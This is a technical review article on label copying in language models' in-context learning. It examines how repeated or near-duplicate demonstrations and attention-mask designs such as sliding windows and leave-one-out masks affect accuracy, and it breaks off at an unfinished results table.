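# Label copying in in-context learning when demonstrations are repeated

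## In-context learning and the ways an example can appear twice

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains a few labelled inputs, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled input, called the query. The model continues the text with a label for the query, without any change to its parameters. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) write the prediction as the label y, from a small set of possible labels, that maximises P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x), where the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the k demonstrations and x is the query.

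In in-context learning, a model can take a shortcut called label copying. If a demonstration appears twice in the prompt, the correct label is already in the context when the model reaches the second copy. The model can then reproduce that label without using the input-label mapping, the rule that connects inputs to labels in the task. The same can happen when the query, or something very similar, is among the demonstrations. This situation is common because several prompting methods deliberately repeat examples or retrieve similar ones. A model that gets right answers by copying may do badly on an input that has no match.

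Take a prompt with four short reviews, d1 to d4, and a fifth without a label:

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | The film was warm and funny. | foo |
| d2 | The soup arrived cold. | bar |
| d3 | The battery died in a week. | bar |
| d4 | The room had a lovely view. | foo |
| query | The battery died in a month. | ? |

In this prompt, praise has the label foo and complaint has the label bar. These labels have no connection with praise or complaint outside the prompt, so a model can learn their meaning only from the demonstrations.

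### Tokens and causal attention

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. It updates these vectors layer by layer, then uses them to predict the next token. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head weights the tokens it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that token's vector. Heads can specialise. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier match of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

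The attention mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a square matrix of ones and zeros, where a one in row i and column j lets token i attend to token j. Language models usually use causal attention, in which every entry with j greater than i is zero, so a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

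This makes the order of the reviews matter. The model processes d1 without the others, and d2 with only d1 before it. Gong and colleagues point out that predicting the label of d1 is therefore a zero-shot task (one without examples), predicting the label of d2 is a one-shot task, and predicting the label of d3 is a two-shot task. The model computes these predictions even though the user never asks for them. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) use the predictions at every label in the prompt to measure performance at every number of demonstrations in a single pass. Copying can therefore happen at the label of a demonstration in the middle of the prompt, as well as at the query.

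### Two ways to reach a label

A model can answer bar for the query by inferring that complaints take the label bar and recognizing a dead battery as a complaint. It can also find the demonstration whose input most resembles the query, here d3, and copy its label. Both methods give bar, so an accuracy score can't distinguish them. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about in-context learning in general, that a correct answer is evidence that the context helped but doesn't show how.

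Applying the mapping and copying the closest demonstration give different answers only on special inputs. For the query "The battery lasted for weeks", the mapping gives foo, but the demonstration closest in wording is still d3, which is labeled bar. Yang and colleagues built a test on this principle using made-up words. In their sample prompt, they define four endings (-or for big, -il for small, -um for one, -nak for many), show "big one zud" as zud-or-um along with two other combinations, and ask for "big many wug". A model writes wug-or-nak if it combines the definitions and wug-or-um if it reuses the closest example. The 17 models they tested were split between the two.

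Lookup can be a sound way to choose a label. In the form of nearest-neighbour classification, it has been a standard method since the 1960s. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) uses it as a baseline, comparing a language model's labels with those the same neighbours would give without the model. When an input has already appeared with its true label, looking it up is about the best a model can do. Lookup fails when the stored label is wrong, or when two similar inputs have different labels, like the battery that died and the battery that lasted.

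An exactly repeated demonstration causes a different problem. If d3 appears twice, the model can label the second copy correctly by looking up the first copy's label, without applying a rule. The second copy also adds no evidence about which rule holds, because any rule that fits the four reviews still fits them when d3 is repeated.

### What can appear twice

| What appears twice | With the reviews | What a lookup finds |
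|---|---|---|
| A demonstration, among the demonstrations | d2, d3, d4, d1, d2, d3, d4, query | At each second copy, the label of the first |
| The query's own input, as a demonstration | "The battery died in a month" with a label, then the query | The stored label, right or wrong |
| A near-duplicate of the query's input | d3 | The label of a similar review, which may not carry over |
| A label, with different inputs | Four different reviews, all labelled foo | No matching input, only foo |
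| The whole prompt | d1 to d4 and the query, then all five again | Labels for d1 to d4, none for the query |
| An example inside a training context | A near-copy of the review whose label the model is learning to predict | The training target itself |

Researchers set up these situations for different purposes, so applying results from one to another requires justification. Gong and colleagues repeat demonstrations in the order shown in the table so that each one has all the others before it. They argue that repetition alone encourages the model to take a shortcut. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, placed the test input among the demonstrations to measure how often a model would follow the label paired with it. In ordinary evaluations, such a match is accidental, and careful experimenters screen for it. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, removed test items whose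 word-based similarity to a text in the pool of examples was at least 0.9 out of 1.

Near-duplicates are much more common because people deliberately select them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025), a survey of how data affects in-context learning, puts similarity to the test input first among the desirable qualities of demonstrations and describes many methods that retrieve the nearest labelled examples for each query. The better such a method works, the closer its demonstrations are to copies of the query.

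When only a label recurs, the model has no matching input to find. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that were all labelled cat, followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, against 51% to 86% with balanced labels. In Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six, accuracy was 42% with seven cat labels out of eight and zero with all eight. This looks like copying, but a model that had inferred the rule "always answer cat" would behave the same way, and eight identical labels are good evidence for that rule, as Liu notes. In a variant, the labels came from five nonsense words, so no constant rule fits. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on dog, which is harder to explain as an inferred rule.

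Repeating the whole prompt can also help for a reason unrelated to labels. Causal attention prevents a token from drawing on later text, but each token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models without step-by-step reasoning in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Accuracy rose significantly (at the 0.1 level) in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy. Their sample prompts are plain questions without labelled demonstrations, so the first copy contained no answer for the model to look up.

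Duplicates can also occur in the data used to train a model to use demonstrations. In-context fine-tuning trains a model to predict a target that follows labelled examples. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contrast Matters* that if related examples always precede the target, the model learns to copy from them at the expense of in-weights learning. In-weights learning stores knowledge of a task in the model's parameters, so the model can use it without demonstrations.

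### Two senses of copying

Papers use the word "copying" for at least two behaviours. In one, input-matched copying, the model repeats the label of a demonstration whose input is identical or very similar to the current input. The "copying effect" described by Lyu and colleagues is an example. In their illustration, the current input is a review of a music or video player that ends "but it's not worth the price", and one of the three demonstrations reads "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "great" when that demonstration was labelled "great" and "terrible" when it was labelled "terrible", with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

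Blind copying is the reproduction of a label from the context whether or not its input resembles the current one. Malu and colleagues distinguish it from copying by matching inputs by shuffling the labels in the context. The demonstrations include a paraphrase of the current input, but no input keeps its own label. A model that matches inputs returns the wrong label now paired with the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly may return any of the other labels, including the correct one by chance.

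*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) uses a looser definition, which counts any wrong answer that matches a label in the prompt as copying, regardless of the inputs. In its example, the task is to count the vowels in a name. The prompt gives New York with the label 2 and Lyon with the label 1, then asks for Florida. The correct answer is 3, so a model that writes 1 or 2 has made a copying error. This definition works for tasks with many possible answers. It would not work for the reviews, because foo and bar both appear in the prompt and every error would count as copying, whatever its cause. The definition also misses correct answers that the model reached by copying.

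The "demonstration shortcut" in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) is a model's reliance on what words meant in pretraining, at the expense of the pairs in the prompt. It differs from the copying bias of Ali and colleagues, although Schoch and Ji list the two together. In Jang and colleagues' example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had to classify an article about a video game, for which the right label was technology. It answered business after a set of demonstrations with mostly business-related texts, and sports after a set that leaned towards sport. Both sets had the same labels in the same order, so the subject matter of the texts changed the answer.

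### Random labels and arbitrary labels

A model can copy labels only if the labels in its prompt affect its answer, and results from 2022 gave some reason to doubt that they do. Min and colleagues replaced the labels of 16 demonstrations with random ones from the task's own label set. They tested six models, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 datasets. Performance mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. However, they also report some much larger losses, including nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a financial dataset.

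A model that already knows a task can do it well even when the demonstrations have random labels. Film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", for example, are enough to identify the task as sentiment classification, regardless of which label each review has. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition, and uses task learning to mean picking up a new mapping from the demonstrations. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no clue to the task, and found that small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. They also flipped every label in the demonstrations but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that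 of small models barely changed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) stresses that flipping and randomising labels are different tests, since a model given random labels still has to give the true answer, whereas flipped labels define a new mapping to learn.

However, a model can still copy arbitrary labels. They make it depend on the prompt, but it can meet that need by looking up the repeated example and copying its label. The label "bar" beside d3 is as easy to copy as "negative" would be.

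Kossen and colleagues later reran the random-label experiment and disagreed with the 2022 conclusion. They measured the probability that models gave to the right label, which is more sensitive than accuracy, and Llama-2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine of their tasks. They suggest three other reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It mostly used 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more harm as demonstrations are added; only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models are affected more; and on some tasks performance may have been close to chance to begin with. Kossen and colleagues also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that cannot have been in the training data. Llama-2 models learned the task from the prompt and did better than chance. However, models did not fully overcome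 preferences from pretraining, and they relied more on demonstrations near the query.

Similarity probably also explains part of the disagreement. Min and colleagues sampled their demonstrations at random, so few can have closely resembled the query. Lyu and colleagues compared true and random labels on three sets of reviews. The two gave similar results with random demonstrations, but random labels did significantly worse when the demonstrations were the query's nearest neighbours. Input-matched copying would produce this pattern, because a wrong label does the most damage when its input resembles the query closely enough for the model to copy the label.

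Bodner reports a recent case from decision models, which read a text and estimate how likely each of several given answers is to be right. When the demonstrations were nearest neighbours drawn from a pool with 30% wrong labels, one model, Jev, lost 7.0 points and six others lost 12.6 on average. Deleting the affected examples lowered scores by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them, so the wrong labels did harm beyond the loss of good examples. The harm was also greater when the wrong labels all named the same rival option than when they were spread over several. Bodner attributes this difference, which a match between inputs does not explain, to a bias towards whichever label occurs most often.

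## Repeated demonstrations and the attention masks that hide the first copy

Under causal attention, nothing in d4 can affect the vectors at d1, however many layers the model has, because every layer applies the same mask. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* to prove that a simplified transformer with causal attention, given a shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle, cannot restore the original order at any depth. At least one element would have to move from a later position to an earlier one. Two layers are enough without the mask, or with blank tokens after the input that give the model later positions to work in.

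Gong and colleagues see the restriction as wasteful because demonstrations have no natural order, yet each can attend to only about half of the others on average. The restriction still lowers recent models' accuracy on other tasks. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), 21 models with causal attention answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 14.7% lower when the passage came after the question and options, where the options could not attend to it. The models could still recall the options, so forgetting does not explain the drop.

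When Gong and colleagues removed the causal mask and let demonstrations attend in both directions, two LLaMA models scored 45.15% and 47.84%, not far above the 43.06% expected from guessing. They attribute the low scores to LLaMA having been trained only with causal attention. They kept the attention causal and changed the text instead.

### The repeated sequence and its window

For four demonstrations, the new prompt is d2′ d3′ d4′ d1 d2 d3 d4 q, where a prime marks the first copy of a demonstration and q is the query. When the model reaches d1, it has already processed copies of the other three. The prompt doesn't repeat d1 because d1 already comes before d2, d3 and d4.

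The drawback is that the model can take a shortcut at d3, the second battery review, by looking up the label at d3′. It can do the same at d2 and d4.

Gong and colleagues block this lookup with a sliding window, which limits how far back each part of the prompt can attend. For K demonstrations:

- d_i can attend to d′_(i+1) … d′_K d_1 … d_i
- q can attend to d_1 … d_K and itself

The token that marks the start of the text stays available to everything. As the window moves forward, one demonstration enters and its first copy leaves, so each window holds exactly one copy of every demonstration. For K = 4, these are the other demonstrations available at each point:

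| | Regular prompt | Plain repetition | Repetition with the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | none | d2′ d3′ d4′ | d2′ d3′ d4′ |
| d2 | d1 | d2′ d3′ d4′ d1 | d3′ d4′ d1 |
| d3 | d1 d2 | d2′ d3′ d4′ d1 d2 | d4′ d1 d2 |
| d4 | d1 d2 d3 | d2′ d3′ d4′ d1 d2 d3 | d1 d2 d3 |
| q | d1 d2 d3 d4 | d2′ d3′ d4′ d1 d2 d3 d4 | d1 d2 d3 d4 |

With the window, each repeated demonstration can attend to three others but not to its own first copy. The query can attend to the same four demonstrations as in a regular prompt, but the model has processed each of them in a fuller context.

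### What the experiments found

Gong and colleagues tested the method on Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, without any further training. The six tasks were sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), textual entailment (CB and RTE), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). All the labels were arbitrary. Each result with random demonstrations is the average of 16 runs, which combined four prompt templates with four random draws of demonstrations. For tasks with large test sets, they used a sample of 200 examples.

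They also ran the comparison with demonstrations retrieved for each query. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the two largest models.

| | 65B, six tasks | 30B, six tasks | 65B, SST-2 | 30B, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random demonstrations** | | | | |
| Regular prompt | 59.83 | 52.71 | 59.82 | 55.18 |
| Plain repetition | 60.18 | 54.02 | 63.66 | 59.91 |
| Repetition with the window | 64.96 | 56.55 | 75.76 | 69.32 |
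| **Retrieved demonstrations** | | | | |
| Regular prompt | 69.87 | 63.10 | 74.75 | 65.62 |
| Plain repetition | 71.28 | 67.34 | 77.13 | 73.63 |
| Repetition with the window | 74.27 | 68.73 | 87.38 | 82.13 |

With random demonstrations, plain repetition added 0.35 points for the 65B model and 1.31 for the 30B model. Adding the window raised the total gain to 5.13 and 3.84 points. More than half of that came from SST-2. On the other five tasks, the average gain over a regular prompt was about 3.0 points at 65B and 1.8 at 30B. The 13B and 7B models gained about 1.1 and 0.4 points across all six tasks, having started only a few points above guessing.

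On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects, the windowed method raised the 65B model's score from 62.20% to 63.66%. It helped in the humanities and social sciences, but the score in science and mathematics fell from 51.84% to 51.57%.

### Whether the window works by preventing copying

Gong and colleagues attribute the gap between plain repetition and the windowed version to label copying. They think repetition gives the demonstrations a richer context, but copying cancels most of the benefit until the window removes it. This is a reasonable guess, but there is little evidence for it.

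Plain repetition did not lower the average. At 65B it did slightly worse than a regular prompt on four of the six tasks, by at most 1.11 points, and better on the other two. This could mean that repetition has a benefit and a cost of equal size, or that it makes little difference either way. The results with retrieved demonstrations fit the explanation less well. Plain repetition raised the 30B average by 4.2 points and the window added only another 1.4, so most of the gain came while the model could still use the shortcut. At 65B, repetition added 1.4 points and the window added 3.0. These figures are not averaged over random draws, because retrieval always returns the same demonstrations, and a difference of a point or two may be noise.

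No one measured copying in this set-up either. A simple check would be whether the correct label becomes much more probable at d3 when d3′ is available. A better test would change the label of d3′, leave d3 unchanged, and check whether the prediction at d3 changes to match. The direct measurements of copying come from a different set-up, in which the test input itself is among the demonstrations.

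It is also unclear why copying at d3 should hurt the answer to the query. The prompt supplies the label of d3 whatever the model predicts there, and the model's parameters don't change, so copying at d3 can't train it to copy at the query. Any harm has to reach the query through the vectors at the demonstrations. Perhaps these vectors carry less information about the mapping when an earlier match already gives the label. Or perhaps three successful lookups in a row make the model look for another match at the query, which has none. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

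The biggest difficulty is that the window changes several things at once. Compared with plain repetition at K = 4, it cuts nine connections between parts of the prompt:

| Connections the window cuts | Number | What they gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| d2 to d2′, d3 to d3′, d4 to d4′ | 3 | A demonstration's own earlier label |
| d3 to d2′, d4 to d2′, d4 to d3′ | 3 | An extra copy of another demonstration |
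| q to d2′, d3′ and d4′ | 3 | Extra copies at the query |

Only the three connections in the top row allow the shortcut that the window is meant to block. The three connections at the query could matter just as much, because without the window the query attends to both copies of d2, d3 and d4, and the first copies have less context before them than the second.

The duplicates also change the balance of labels. The four reviews have two foo and two bar. After plain repetition, the query can attend to three foo and four bar, because d1 appears only once. If d1 were the only foo, the share of foo would fall from one in four to one in seven. The window restores the original counts, which alone would help a model biased towards frequent labels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) balances the labels in its prompts wherever possible to exclude this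 kind of explanation, whereas Gong and colleagues drew demonstrations at random. They report that their method combines well with calibration, a correction for a model's preference among labels, which is some evidence that label balance doesn't fully explain the improvement.

A cleaner experiment would cut only the three connections in the top row, then only the three at the query, and compare the results. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has since used controls of this kind, with pairs of prompts that are identical token for token except for two labels.

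### The collapse with many demonstrations

The largest drop for plain repetition came with longer prompts. Gong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations, K, for LLaMA-65B on SST-2. All three methods improved at first and were about equal by K = 16. Plain repetition then lost 12.02 points between K = 24 and K = 30 and another 25.24 between K = 30 and K = 40, while the windowed version had no comparable fall.

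They offer two explanations for the fall in accuracy, copying and the length of the prompt, and length could account for all of it. A repeated prompt contains 2K − 1 demonstrations, which is 47 at K = 24, 59 at K = 30 and 79 at K = 40. LLaMA's context length is 2,048 tokens. If a review and its template take 35 tokens, 47 demonstrations take 1,645 tokens and 59 take 2,065, so the prompt would pass the limit between K = 24 and K = 30, the same interval in which accuracy begins to fall.

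Length could still explain why plain repetition fails, even though the windowed prompt is just as long and works. LLaMA represents position through the distance between tokens, and in the windowed version each token attends only to the start token and to tokens at most K demonstrations back. At K = 40 and 35 tokens per demonstration, that distance is 1,400 tokens, well within the range LLaMA encountered in training. Both explanations therefore predict that plain repetition will fail and the windowed version will work. Testing a prompt with 59 different reviews and no repetition would help separate them. If that prompt also failed, length would be the likelier cause.

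### Narrower windows and the start token

Gong and colleagues also varied the window size, W, using retrieved demonstrations. W is the number of demonstrations in each window, including the current one. The query can still attend to all four demonstrations.

| | Others available to each demonstration | 65B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular prompt | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 69.87 | 63.10 |
| W = 1 | 0 | 60.83 | 52.78 |
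| W = 2 | 1 | 71.33 | 60.83 |
| W = 3 | 2 | 74.01 | 65.70 |
| W = 4 | 3 | 74.27 | 68.73 |

With W = 1, the model processes each demonstration alone, so it cannot copy between them, but accuracy is about nine or ten points below that of a regular prompt. The demonstrations therefore need some access to one another. Letting each one attend to one neighbour was enough to match or beat the regular prompt at 65B, but not at 30B. When the window was full but the query could attend to only three demonstrations, accuracy dropped to 70.99% and 64.44%.

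In a separate test, Gong and colleagues removed the start token from the moving window. Accuracy with random demonstrations fell to 32.20% at 65B and 12.96% at 30B, far below guessing. They suggest that LLaMA, whose training sequences all began with this token, treats a window without it as a fragment rather than a valid text.

Work on long texts suggests a somewhat different cause. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so even when there is nothing useful to fetch, the weight has to go somewhere. In many models it goes to the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), a window of 1,024 recent tokens that left out the opening ones gave a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 5,158. Adding back four opening tokens fixed the problem. Four line breaks in their place worked about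 as well, so a token's position seems to matter more than its identity. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that models with a sliding window form the sink on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token of each window, which is consistent with the need to keep LLaMA's start token in reach.

Editing an attention mask can make accuracy collapse for reasons that have nothing to do with labels, so a change in accuracy after such an edit is weak evidence about copying unless the rest of the model still works normally. The effect of such an edit may also depend on the architecture. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for an attention sink. A model with such gates might tolerate the loss of its start token much better than LLaMA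 did.

### The two-hop path

Gong and colleagues say that the window prevents information leakage. It does so within a single layer, but a transformer has many. The window stops d3 from attending to d3′, yet it lets d2 attend to d3′ and lets d3 attend to d2. The label can therefore take two steps:

1. In one layer, tokens in d2 draw on d3′ and take in something about the battery review and its label.
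2. In a later layer, tokens in d3 draw on those tokens in d2, which now carry that information.

The label can also pass through d1. Similar paths lead from d2′ to d2 through d1, and from d4′ to d4 through d1, d2 or d3. Only d1 has no such path leading to it, because it has no earlier copy.

Sliding windows generally let information reach a token from outside its window. *CItruS* (2024) explains that a token collects what its neighbours held at the previous layer, including information from outside its own window. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) states that after l layers with a window of w tokens, information can have come from up to l × w tokens away. Designers of long-context models want this reach, but it can also let through an answer that a mask was meant to hide.

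Copying by this route is harder than a direct lookup, because the model would have to store the battery review's label in the tokens of a sentence about cold soup, along with enough of the review's wording to match it with d3. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that such indirect information becomes diluted and decays exponentially, so the useful reach is far shorter than l × w. That argument applies less strongly here, because the label needs only one intermediate step.

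Some of this information flow is intended, such as when d2 draws on d3′ and comes to represent that complaints take the label bar. The only problem is that when d3 then draws on d2, part of the evidence for this rule is d3's own label.

A simple test would be to change the label of d3′ with the window in place. Because the window blocks the direct connection, any effect on the prediction at d3 must come through other demonstrations. Changing the label also changes the evidence about the mapping, so the fair comparison is with the effect on an unrelated complaint in the same position. If the prediction for the battery review moved more, its own label would be reaching it through the other demonstrations. Researchers could then locate the route with attention knockout, which *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses to block attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers and check whether the answer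 changes.

Comparing window sizes gives only weak evidence about the effect of label leakage. The label of d4′ needs four steps to reach d4 with W = 2, through d1, d2 and d3 in turn, but only two with W = 3 or W = 4. LLaMA-65B still did better with repeated demonstrations at W = 2 than with the regular prompt, so the benefit of repetition probably doesn't depend on the label leaking easily. The lower score at W = 2 could come from the longer path or from the context lost with a narrower window.

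### A mask that closes the path

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, arrived at repeated demonstrations from a different problem. The order of demonstrations can change a model's answers, and they wanted a method whose answer would be the same in any order. They also required what they call information non-leakage: the prediction for an example must stay the same if its own label changes while everything else is fixed. In symbols, for any two labels y_i and y_i′,

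f(…, x_i, y_i, …)_i = f(…, x_i, y_i′, …)_i

where f(·)_i is the prediction for example i. A regular prompt meets this condition, because each label comes after the point where the model predicts it. Plain repetition does not, since a change to an example's label changes it in both copies. The sliding window fails as well, at least in principle, because of the two-hop path.

Fang and colleagues prove that, when each example appears once, there is no leakage if and only if the examples can be ordered so that none attends to a later one. This rules out a design in which every example attends to all the others but not to itself. In that design, d2 and d3 attend to each other, so the label of d3 returns to d3 after two layers. They also prove that the only masks that satisfy both of their requirements are those in which each example attends only to itself. This is essentially the W = 1 arrangement,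 which did very badly with LLaMA because the examples have no context. Fang and colleagues reject it for the same reason.

A second copy gets around the problem. Their method, InvICL, puts all the examples in the prompt twice and then adds the query. With four demonstrations, the order is d1′ d2′ d3′ d4′ d1 d2 d3 d4 q, and the mask works as follows:

- Each first copy attends only to itself.
- Each second copy attends to itself and to the first copies of the other examples. For d3 these are d1′, d2′ and d4′.
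- The query attends to itself and to the four second copies.

This leave-one-out mask blocks the two-hop path. The label in d3′ can reach d1, d2 and d4, but d3 does not attend to any of them. It attends to d1′, d2′ and d4′, each of which attends only to itself at every layer. Adding layers makes no difference, because information moves only from first copies to second copies and then to the query. The only condition is that attention within each example stays causal, so that the input in d3 cannot attend to the label that follows it.

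*LEAP* (2026) uses nearly the same construction in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once. When it tests a position, it hides that position's candidate tokens from it and also stops candidates from attending to one another. Without the second restriction, information about the hidden tokens could still reach the position through other candidates.

Closing the path makes the context shallower. In the method of Gong and colleagues, d4 can draw on d3 after d3 has drawn on d4′, d1 and d2. In InvICL, every second copy draws on examples that the model processed in isolation. Fang and colleagues also had to change how the model represents position, numbering each example's tokens from the same starting point so that no example counts as earlier than another.

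### What the leave-one-out results show

Because these masks differ so much from those used in pretraining, Fang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their models with each one. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024), which alters a mask without fine-tuning, warns that unfamiliar inputs can introduce small errors that later layers amplify. In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters), eight demonstrations and 142 tasks, which they split into training and test tasks in seven ways.

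| Method | All test tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Regular causal attention | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Full attention among examples | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Each example alone (a method called PCW) | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

InvICL's gain over regular attention was half a point on all tasks and nearly five points in subject areas absent from training. Almost three quarters of that larger gain came from two of the seven divisions. The differences were smaller with other models. In unfamiliar subject areas, InvICL raised the average from 42.1 to 42.7 for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and from 30.5 to 32.4 for Pythia (2.8 billion).

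Fang and colleagues also tested the other methods with the doubled prompt, training on tasks with plenty of data and testing on tasks with little. Regular attention rose from 43.4 to 43.8, while InvICL scored 45.1. The 0.4 gain is smaller than the variation of 0.76 they report for regular attention in this setting. Repetition again did no harm and hardly helped, even though fine-tuning had given the model a chance to adapt to the copies.

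We can't attribute the remaining 1.3 points to the absence of leakage, because the mask also reduces the effect of order, which was its main purpose. With regular attention, shuffling the demonstrations changed the prediction 25% of the time. The new mask alone cut this to 10%, and the mask together with the new position numbers cut it to zero. The method with full attention leaks and scored worse than regular attention, but it also departs further from the model's pretraining.

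The training objective weakens the case further. In the experiments on real tasks, Fang and colleagues trained the models to predict only the label of the final query, so a model gained nothing directly by copying a label at one of the demonstrations. In their experiments on artificial regression problems, the objective covered the prediction at every example, so a leak would have let a model lower its training error without learning the task. InvICL learned faster than the alternatives on these problems, and after 50,000 epochs it was the only method that performed well. This is better evidence that leakage matters during training than that it matters when someone repeats demonstrations in a prompt for a trained model.

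### Repetition in later models

The LLaMA figures date from 2023, and no one appears to have rerun the windowed method on newer models. The largest model in the leave-one-out experiments had 2.8 billion parameters. Later work has mostly repeated text without masking any of it. Leviathan and colleagues repeated whole prompts, and *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only selected tokens, which raised accuracy on one set of questions from 79.8% to 81.4%. Neither method depends on labelled demonstrations, so these gains are little evidence about label copying.

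The closest later test of repeated demonstrations is in *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), which duplicated labelled images in prompts for Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that takes both images and text. Repetition clearly helped when the model had a single example from which to learn a made-up name for a kind of object, a task that mostly requires remembering which label went with which input. It did not help consistently on other tasks. The paper suggests that repetition strengthens the link between an object and its name, while a task such as working out an unknown arithmetic operation needs varied examples.

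## When the test input is already among the demonstrations

A direct way to measure copying is to include the query among the demonstrations and change that demonstration's label. Suppose the query is "The battery died in a week", which is also the review in d3. A model that copies will answer with whichever label d3 has, foo or bar, regardless of what the other reviews suggest.

### One planted duplicate

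Lyu and colleagues ran this test on CR, a dataset of positive and negative customer reviews. They used GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. One demonstration had the same input as the query, with either the right label or the wrong one.

| | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with ordinary demonstrations | 84.4% | 85.5% |
| Answers that match a duplicate with the right label | 90.8% | 94.2% |
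| Answers that match a duplicate with the wrong label | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The baseline in the top row comes from another experiment in the same paper. GPT-J was right 84.4% of the time without a duplicate, so a correctly labeled duplicate added only about 6 points, and most of the 90.8% agreement would have occurred without copying. Duplicates with the wrong label give much stronger evidence of copying. CR has only two labels, so the share of answers that match the wrong label is also the error rate. It rose from about 16% to 74% for GPT-J and from 14.5% to 81.7% for GPT-NeoX.

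GPT-J classified 90.8% of reviews correctly when the duplicate had the right label and 26.1% when it had the wrong one. If the reviews in the two conditions were equally difficult, its answer depended on the duplicate's label for at least 64.7% of them. The corresponding minimum for GPT-NeoX is 75.9%.

A single duplicate of the test input with a wrong label lowered GPT-J's performance by 58 points. When Min and colleagues gave the model randomly chosen demonstrations with only incorrect labels, its classification performance fell by nearly 10%. The datasets differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A bias towards frequent labels can't explain it either, because changing one label in 16 barely affects how often each label appears. This is good evidence that the model copies the label of the demonstration that matches the test input.

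However, Lyu and colleagues used "channel" scoring, which puts each possible label before the review and compares how probable the review's text is after it, so the model never had to produce a label. The answer is the label y that maximises P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y). If d3 has the wrong label foo, the text "The battery died in a week" has already followed foo once, which probably makes it more likely after foo than after bar. Foo would then be chosen because the model is copying the review's text. The size of the effect could be different with the usual method, which asks for the label after the review.

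### Similar demonstrations with random labels

Exact duplicates are rare in practice, so the earlier finding that random labels did more harm with nearest neighbours is more relevant to ordinary prompts. Lyu and colleagues obtained this result with GPT-J and found the neighbours using SimCSE, a model that represents sentences as vectors. They attribute the extra harm to copying.

Label frequency could also explain part of the result. Similar reviews tend to have the same true label, so when the neighbours have their true labels, the right answer is often the most common label in the prompt. Random labels remove that majority, so a model that tends to predict the most common label would do well with true labels and badly with random ones, even if it never compared the query with any demonstration. The planted duplicate avoids this problem, so it is the better test of matching.

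### Two remedies

The method in *Z-ICL* is meant for tasks with no labelled examples. It retrieves sentences that resemble the query from a large collection of text and gives them random labels. These pairs show the model what kind of text to expect and which answers are possible, but many of the labels are wrong, so a model that copies them will make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues made two changes to discourage copying:

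- **Neighbouring sentences.** The prompt contains the sentence next to each retrieved one in the original text, which is usually similar in subject and style but less like the query.
- **Synonym labels.** The demonstrations have labels such as "good" and "bad", while the model must choose between "great" and "terrible".

The table gives average accuracy with channel scoring. The text collection covered the subject areas of six datasets but not those of the other three.

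| | GPT-J, six covered | GPT-J, three others | GPT-NeoX, six covered | GPT-NeoX, three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
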